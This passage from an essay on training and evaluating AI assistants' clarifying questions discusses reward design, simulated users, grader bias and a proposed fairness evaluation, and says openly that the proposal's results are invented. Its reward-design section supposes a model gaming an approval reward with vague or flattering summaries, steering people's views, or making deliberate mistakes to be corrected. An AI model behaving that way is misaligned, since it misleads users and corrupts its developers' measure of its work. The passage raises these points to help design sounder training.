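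### Rewarding an understanding the person accepts

Counting hidden units assumes that the person had a complete request in mind from the start. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often untrue. Someone who wants "original" essays may not know whether they mean new ideas or an unusual style until they see how a system has applied the word. The paper's system, Attrify, shows people its interpretations and lets them accept, reject or refine them. Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with VagueBench, which fixes the user's preferences in advance even though those preferences may change during a conversation.

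A developer could therefore reward an assistant when the person endorses its final summary of their situation and what they want. This would suit a tenant who decides whether to stay or leave only after hearing what each would involve. The assistant could also reach that summary in any way, including by asking the person once to talk and getting a long answer. Holter and colleagues compared their system with an ordinary language model in a study with 32 people, but didn't use people's acceptance to train an assistant.

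People may accept summaries that are wrong, just as some of Smith's clients were happy with lawyers who had missed important facts. A model could earn the reward by writing vague or flattering summaries. It might also steer people towards a view that is easy to summarise. Holter and colleagues warn that too much guidance from a system can push users towards particular interpretations.

Checking the summary against known facts would help with a simulated tenant, but not with a real person whose goal is still changing. Rewarding corrections instead of approval wouldn't solve the problem either, because a model could learn to make mistakes for people to correct.

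### Charging for effort

Researchers have already tested some ways of penalizing models for the effort they demand of users. CollabLLM penalizes the amount of text, and DialogGRPO penalizes further questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) uses such a penalty to test models. In its tests, K2-Think V2 often worked out what the user wanted and would have looked like a good interviewer without the penalty, but it took so many turns that its overall reward was strongly negative.

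The model will learn to ask different questions depending on what the penalty counts. A penalty for each turn favours long questions with several parts, while a penalty for each word favours yes/no questions, because they can be answered in one word. The per-word penalty would also apply to the whole asthma account, though the tenant may have wanted to tell it. Neither penalty measures how hard it is to find a court paper or to tell a stranger about a debt.

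Developers could ask people to rate how tiring or intrusive they found each question, and use the ratings to set the training penalty for asking questions. But people who find questions especially burdensome may leave before rating them, so the penalty would probably be too low for those people.

### Training for the worst-served style

Most training optimizes the average reward. Suppose one way of questioning recovers 90% of the relevant facts from people who answer specific questions but only 60% from people who tell linked stories, while another recovers 75% from both. If four fifths of the simulated users answer specific questions, the first method averages 84%, so training favors it. A developer who wanted the best result for the worst-served group would choose the second.

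In 2019, Shiori Sagawa and three colleagues tested this idea on systems that classified images and text. They found that the method did little for the worst-served groups in large models without extra constraints to stop the models from memorising the training examples. Using it to train how an assistant asks questions remains a proposal.

The method makes results worse for the majority, who in this example would lose 15 percentage points so that a smaller group could gain 15. It can also focus training on the wrong people. If one simulated user refuses to answer anything, that user will always have the worst results, and training may focus mostly on a conversation that no question can improve.

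The designers also have to decide which styles exist and which simulated users belong to each. If they leave out people who paste in a document and write "what do I do", the training won't protect those people. If they treat the tenant's asthma account and the tenant's scraps as a single "disorganised" style, an assistant could improve that group's result by handling one well and the other badly.

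## How could questioning be evaluated without assuming one way of telling?

Testing an assistant involves many of the same choices as training it. A test needs someone to play the user and a way to measure the result, and either can favour people who tell their problems in order.

### Actors, patients and stand-ins

Medical schools faced the first difficulty long before chatbots, because their students often practise on actors. For *Listen to the outpatient* (2018), Takahashi, Aomatsu and colleagues held 13 focus groups with 70 medical students at Nagoya University in Japan. The students had interviewed actors and hospital inpatients. They had also recently met outpatients, and had then played some of them in role-plays for their classmates.

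The students found the actors' accounts well organised. One student said he could write up an actor's illness "completely without additional information". But outpatients mixed their symptoms with the rest of their lives and jumped between topics. One patient kept talking about a wedding held around the time of an earlier hospital visit, and couldn't remember which operations he'd had. The wedding seemed irrelevant to the student, though the patient may have been using it to date the visit.

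Outpatients could also change their answers, which the researchers call "irreproducibility". One told a student he had "stopped drinking", then told the doctor he was still drinking. An actor with a fixed script won't do that, so students who practise only on actors may never learn to ask what "stopped" means.

One student had been annoyed when patients jumped from topic to topic, but she did the same when she had to play a patient and remember details on the spot. Inpatients gave smoother accounts, apparently because doctors and students had already asked them the same questions many times. So an account may be disorderly partly because the person hasn't told it often.

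The study relied on the memories and impressions of students at one university, and nobody scored recordings of the accounts. Students who were searching for a diagnosis may also have called anything unrelated to one incoherent. But their description of the actors is a reasonable warning about simulated users, which also work from prepared facts.

### How well do simulated users predict people?

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Both attempted the same tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service test, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches. GPT-4o acted as the shop's agent and succeeded if it made the right changes in the shop's database and told the customer everything the task required. GPT-4o is now old, so its success rates don't show what current assistants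 can do, but the comparison between people and simulated users is still useful.

The researchers first let GPT-4o play both customer and agent, five times per task. They then picked 18 tasks, three at each level of difficulty from no successes in five to five in five. Each participant attempted four of them. To measure how well the simulated customers predicted the human results, the researchers calculated

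calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* × |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

where *hᵢ* is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, *sᵢ* is its success rate with simulated users, and *wᵢ* is that level's share of the human attempts. For example, on tasks where the agent succeeded with 60% of simulated users, it succeeded in 39.0% of attempts by Americans, a gap of 21 points. On tasks where it always failed with simulated users, it succeeded in 30.8%. The formula averages the sizes of these gaps, so an overestimate can't cancel an underestimate.

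| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

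The researchers picked tasks on which the simulated success rate averaged 50%. Speakers of Standard American English had almost the same average, 50.6%, but the calibration error for them was 11.7 points. So a simulator can be right about the average success rate and still be wrong about which tasks are hard.

Among younger participants, the simulated users were the worst match for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indians. The difference in success between speakers of African American Vernacular English and speakers of standard American English remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. All the speakers in the first group were Black and all those in the second were white, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from dialect. The differences in success between countries could easily be due to chance.

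Some calibration error would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task that fails in all five runs probably failed partly by chance, and would do better in another five. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the tasks with less polite simulated users, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level of difficulty. But chance doesn't explain why the error was so much larger for one American group, because the researchers compared both groups with the same runs.

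Two changes to the simulated users each made them better stand-ins for one group of people and worse for another. They had originally said things like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, about twice as often as people. Limiting this reduced the error for African American English speakers by 4.9 points but increased it by 2.4 points for Standard American English speakers. Giving the simulated users a typical name and home city brought them closer to the Indian participants and further from the Kenyan ones.

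### More realistic simulated users

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer agent (GPT-5.2), 451 people and 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to give everything at once, including a full name, email address and order number, while a real customer might write only "I need help with a return under Sarah". A simulator like that playing the tenant with the court paper would mention the hearing in its first message, leaving the assistant little to find out.

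Better instructions don't easily make a simulated user write like a real one. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model told to play someone using a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Even when the model was told to be terse or shown real messages, a detector could still easily recognise its sessions.

Training a simulator works better. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a model on messages from real chatbot users. Then they rewarded it for covering the facts it had been given and for fooling a detector built to distinguish real users from simulated ones. They kept retraining the detector because a simulator trained against a fixed detector soon learned a narrow set of tricks.

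The resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced usable conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best simulator released earlier. A usable conversation had to convey at least 80% of the task and pass as human, a standard that 80.2% of real conversations met. UserLM-2.0 also repeated itself about as often as real people, who used a third of their messages only to repeat things they had already said. But when a task had seven pieces of information, only 12.6% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were usable, and the tenant's case has more.

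As with other simulators trained on real messages, "human" here means similar to people who already use chatbots, and rarer ways of writing may be missing.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, looked for such omissions. They had a model describe how each user behaved, sorted the descriptions into 500 groups, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. Their method distinguishes simulators that miss what real people do from simulators that do things real people rarely do. On writing tasks, two sets of real users differed by 0.02 on one of their measures, while the closest of 24 simulators differed from real users by 0.41. Combining two simulators with complementary habits came closer to real users than either alone.

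That is a good reason to test an assistant with several kinds of simulated user. Some can be deliberately awkward, for example by giving incomplete answers to clarifying questions, which is one of 13 behaviours *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulators to reproduce. But researchers still have to check the results with people. Zhou and colleagues sensibly suggest using simulators for a broad comparison of assistants, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

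### What common yardsticks reward

A test can favour one way of telling through what it measures, even when its users are real people. As in training, counting facts per question favours long questions with several parts, and rewarding brevity penalises the tenant who begins with the boy's asthma.

*Be coherent and become heard* (Vanaken and Hermans, 2020) describes a scheme that psychologists use to score personal memories. The scheme gives up to three points each for context, chronology and theme. An account gets full marks for chronology if a listener can put nearly all the events on a timeline and the teller uses markers such as "the next day". The asthma account would probably lose points for chronology. The scheme may suit research on memory, but an assistant graded with it could raise its score by making everyone retell their account in chronological order.

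Such scales can also rank whole groups. *Life Narratives Are More Other-Centered, More Negative, and Less Coherent in Turkey* reports such a ranking from a comparison with Germany. One of its scales measures how well a reader can tell when things happened and in what order, and another measures how well the story explains how past experiences shaped the teller's personality. Two raters agreed fairly well on the scores, which shows that they applied the manual consistently, but raters trained on the same manual can also share its assumptions about what makes a good story.

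### Do graders prefer tidy accounts?

Ordinary listeners often prefer people who tell coherent stories. Vanaken and Hermans played 107 young Belgians, mostly women, recordings of personal stories that varied in coherence. The listeners were more willing to spend time with the coherent narrators and to support them, and chronology and theme mattered most. But the effect appeared only for happy memories, such as a birthday party. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that listeners would turn against a tenant who gave an incoherent account of an eviction.

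The evidence about imperfect language is more worrying. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) asked 1,536 Japanese people to read one email each and rate its writer on five-point scales. The emails were either written by learners of Japanese or rewritten from those originals by native speakers. The learners scored 1.11 points lower for fluency, which is partly accurate. But they also scored 0.57 lower on a scale of intelligence, competence and education, and 0.49 lower for warmth and trustworthiness, although both versions had the same content. Six language models also rated the learners lower on all three scales. GPT-5.4's gap for competence was 0.62, slightly larger than the human one.

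The bias can also favour languages that are less common in training data. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), model graders' scores for identical content varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 points out of five depending on the language, and Hindi and Hebrew scored higher than French and Spanish. So a developer can't correct for bias just by giving a bonus to everyone whose language is less common or less fluent.

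Models are also poor judges of what it is like to talk to an assistant. GPT-5.1 rated the conversations in Zhou and colleagues' study more favourably than the people who took part in them, by 18% of the scale overall. When Gul and colleagues trained their simulator using a language model's judgments of how natural it sounded as a reward, it ended up less natural than it did without that reward.

None of these experiments had graders mark an assistant's questioning. The closest evidence is from LegalWorld, where the judge model rated clients' legal knowledge lower when the researchers had changed only how organised their accounts were meant to be. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines a grader as biased if its scores change systematically when only the surface of a text changes. An easy, direct check for this bias would be to rearrange the tenant's opening message, stating each date so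 that the facts stay the same, and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. If the assistant's score rises, the grader is giving it credit for how tidy the tenant's message is.

### When the same score means the same thing

Psychologists call the property that such a check looks for measurement invariance. Scores are invariant across groups if people with the same true level of whatever the test measures have the same chances of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formal definition while arguing that personality tests made for humans don't work on language models:

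*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

*X* is the score, *ξ* is the true level of what the test measures, *g* is the group and *F* is the distribution of scores. In a test of questioning, *ξ* could be how well the assistant has understood the person, and *g* could be the form of the account. Once we know how well the assistant understood the tenant, knowing that the tenant wrote in fragments shouldn't help us predict the score.

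A simple model shows two ways this can fail:

score = *α* + *λ* × understanding + noise

Suppose understanding runs from 0 to 10. If *α* is 1 for orderly accounts and 0 for circular ones, and *λ* is 1 for both, an assistant with an understanding of 7 scores 8 on average with orderly accounts and 7 with circular ones, a penalty of one point. If instead *α* is 0 for both but *λ* is 0.8 for circular accounts, the same assistant scores 7 and 5.6. The penalty now grows as understanding improves, so the test understates the progress a developer makes with circular accounts.

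An invariant test can still give different average scores for different kinds of account. If an assistant understands fragmentary accounts less well, a good test should give it lower scores on them. Without invariance, nobody can tell whether a low score comes from the assistant or from the test.

A single item on a marking sheet can also be unfair. "Did the assistant establish the order of events?" is a sensible question about the tenant's rent and heating, but not about someone who wants a form explained. The usual way to find such items is to compare how groups of equal ability score on them. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out that this is hard when a benchmark exists in several languages, because the language itself affects how well models do. A test of questioning has a similar problem unless the researchers know independently what the assistant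 should have understood.

### A proposal: matched facts, told freely

An evaluation could fix the facts in advance, as DLawBench does, but have real people tell them. The design below is a proposal, and its results are invented.

The researchers give participants the tenant's situation as a pile of materials, such as payslips, texts from the sister, a photo of a cold radiator and the court notice, because people would copy the order and wording of a written summary. Participants study the materials until they know the situation, then explain it to an assistant in whatever way they like, with no instruction to be brief, orderly or circular.

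Participants should come from several communities and include people who seldom use chatbots. The researchers assign each person to an assistant at random, so that one assistant doesn't get all the easy conversations. Afterwards, listeners from different backgrounds sort the opening messages by form, and the researchers report how often the listeners disagree.

At the end of each conversation the assistant writes down what it has understood. The scorers check this summary against the facts without seeing the conversation, so they can't reward a tidy transcript.

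| Measure | What the researchers count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recovered | Known facts that appear in the summary | The hearing is on 20 March |
| Facts distorted | Statements that contradict the facts or add to them | "The landlord ignored a written complaint" |
| Unknowns kept unknown | Gaps in the materials that the summary leaves open | The day the heating failed |
| Endorsement | What the teller corrects, and whether they accept the result | There were two reasons for the missing rent |
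| Effort | Time taken, and how tiring or intrusive the teller found the questions | Finding a payslip |

These measures should stay separate, because in a combined score an assistant could offset an invented complaint by asking fewer questions. Effort ratings are practical to collect, since Zhou and colleagues' participants rated both the number of questions and the effort of answering them.

Suppose two assistants recover these shares of the facts.

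| Form of the account | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| In order of time | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Beginning with the asthma | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| In scraps | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Pasted notice | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Worst | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Gap between best and worst | 0.25 | 0.06 |

If the case has 20 facts, assistant A misses two of them on average when people write in order and seven when they write in fragments. A leaderboard that showed only the mean would hide this difference and show the assistants as tied.

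The mean also depends on how many people use each form. If 70% wrote in order and 10% used each of the other forms, A would score 0.84 and B 0.76. Nobody knows the real proportions, which is a good reason to publish the score for each form.

The gap can mislead too, because some opening messages contain far more than others. Suppose the orderly message already contains 80% of the facts, the pasted notice contains 20%, and assistant A loses none of them. If A ends with 90% of the facts in the orderly case and 70% in the notice case, it has recovered half of what was missing from the orderly message, (0.90 − 0.80) / 0.20, and nearly 63% of what was missing from the notice, (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.80. A is therefore better at questioning the person who pasted the notice, but still ends up knowing less about them. The share of missing facts recovered matters to a developer who wants to improve the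 questions, while the tenant cares more about how much the assistant has understood by the time it gives advice.

Chance alone also produces a gap. Suppose recovery rates vary between tellers with a standard deviation of 0.20, and 40 people use each form. Each form's average has a standard error of 0.20 / √40, or about 0.03. An assistant that treated all four forms equally well would still show a gap of 0.06 to 0.07 on average, because the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of the four averages. B's gap is therefore no evidence that it treats anyone worse, but A's is much too large to be due to chance.

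Role-play also has drawbacks. Participants who can't lose a home may be calmer and more forthcoming than a real tenant, and people who choose to write in fragments may differ from other participants in more than style. A smaller study could follow people with real problems, with their consent, and have a lawyer establish the facts afterwards. The cases would differ from one another, but the study would show whether the assistants rank in the same order outside role-play.

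### Politeness, equal failure and the list of facts

Endorsement is the least trustworthy of the five measures, because gratuitous concurrence, or saying yes regardless of whether one agrees, may be more common in some groups than in others. In a role-play, the researchers could add one false statement to some of the summaries and count who objects. If 10% of the people who told the story in order did not object, compared with 30% of those who wrote in fragments, approval from the second group would be weaker evidence that a summary was accurate. The researchers shouldn't try this with a real tenant, who might repeat the false statement to a judge.

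Relying on facts alone, without endorsement, would also lose information. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check as successful, and a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these people were probably wrong, since they couldn't see the shop's database, but the automatic check has known errors too. When a person's rating and the check disagree, someone should read the conversation.

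An assistant can achieve a small gap by doing badly with everyone. One that recovered half the facts from each of the four tenants would have a gap of zero, but would do worse with every tenant than assistant A. Equal recovery rates can also hide different omissions. If an assistant misses the exact rent with one tenant and the hearing with another, it misses one fact from each, but only the second tenant is at risk of losing their home as a result. The test should therefore report separately how often the assistant finds out about the hearing.

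That means deciding that the hearing matters more than the rent figure. Every test involves such decisions, because somebody has to write the list of facts. A lawyer might include every payment and leave out the nights the boy slept at his aunt's, which the tenant may see as the main point. The researchers can reduce this bias by asking tellers, before they see the summary, what it must include, and adding those items to the lawyer's list. Tellers and lawyers may still disagree about what matters most. The hearing's importance is among the easier things to judge, because the court can decide without the tenant however the tenant tells the story.

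Silence is harder to score. If a tenant doesn't want to discuss money and the assistant respects that, its recovery rate falls. Counting those missing facts as failures would reward prying, but excusing every missing fact would reward an assistant that gives up at the first short answer. The researchers could ask tellers afterwards which facts they chose to withhold, and leave only those out of the score.
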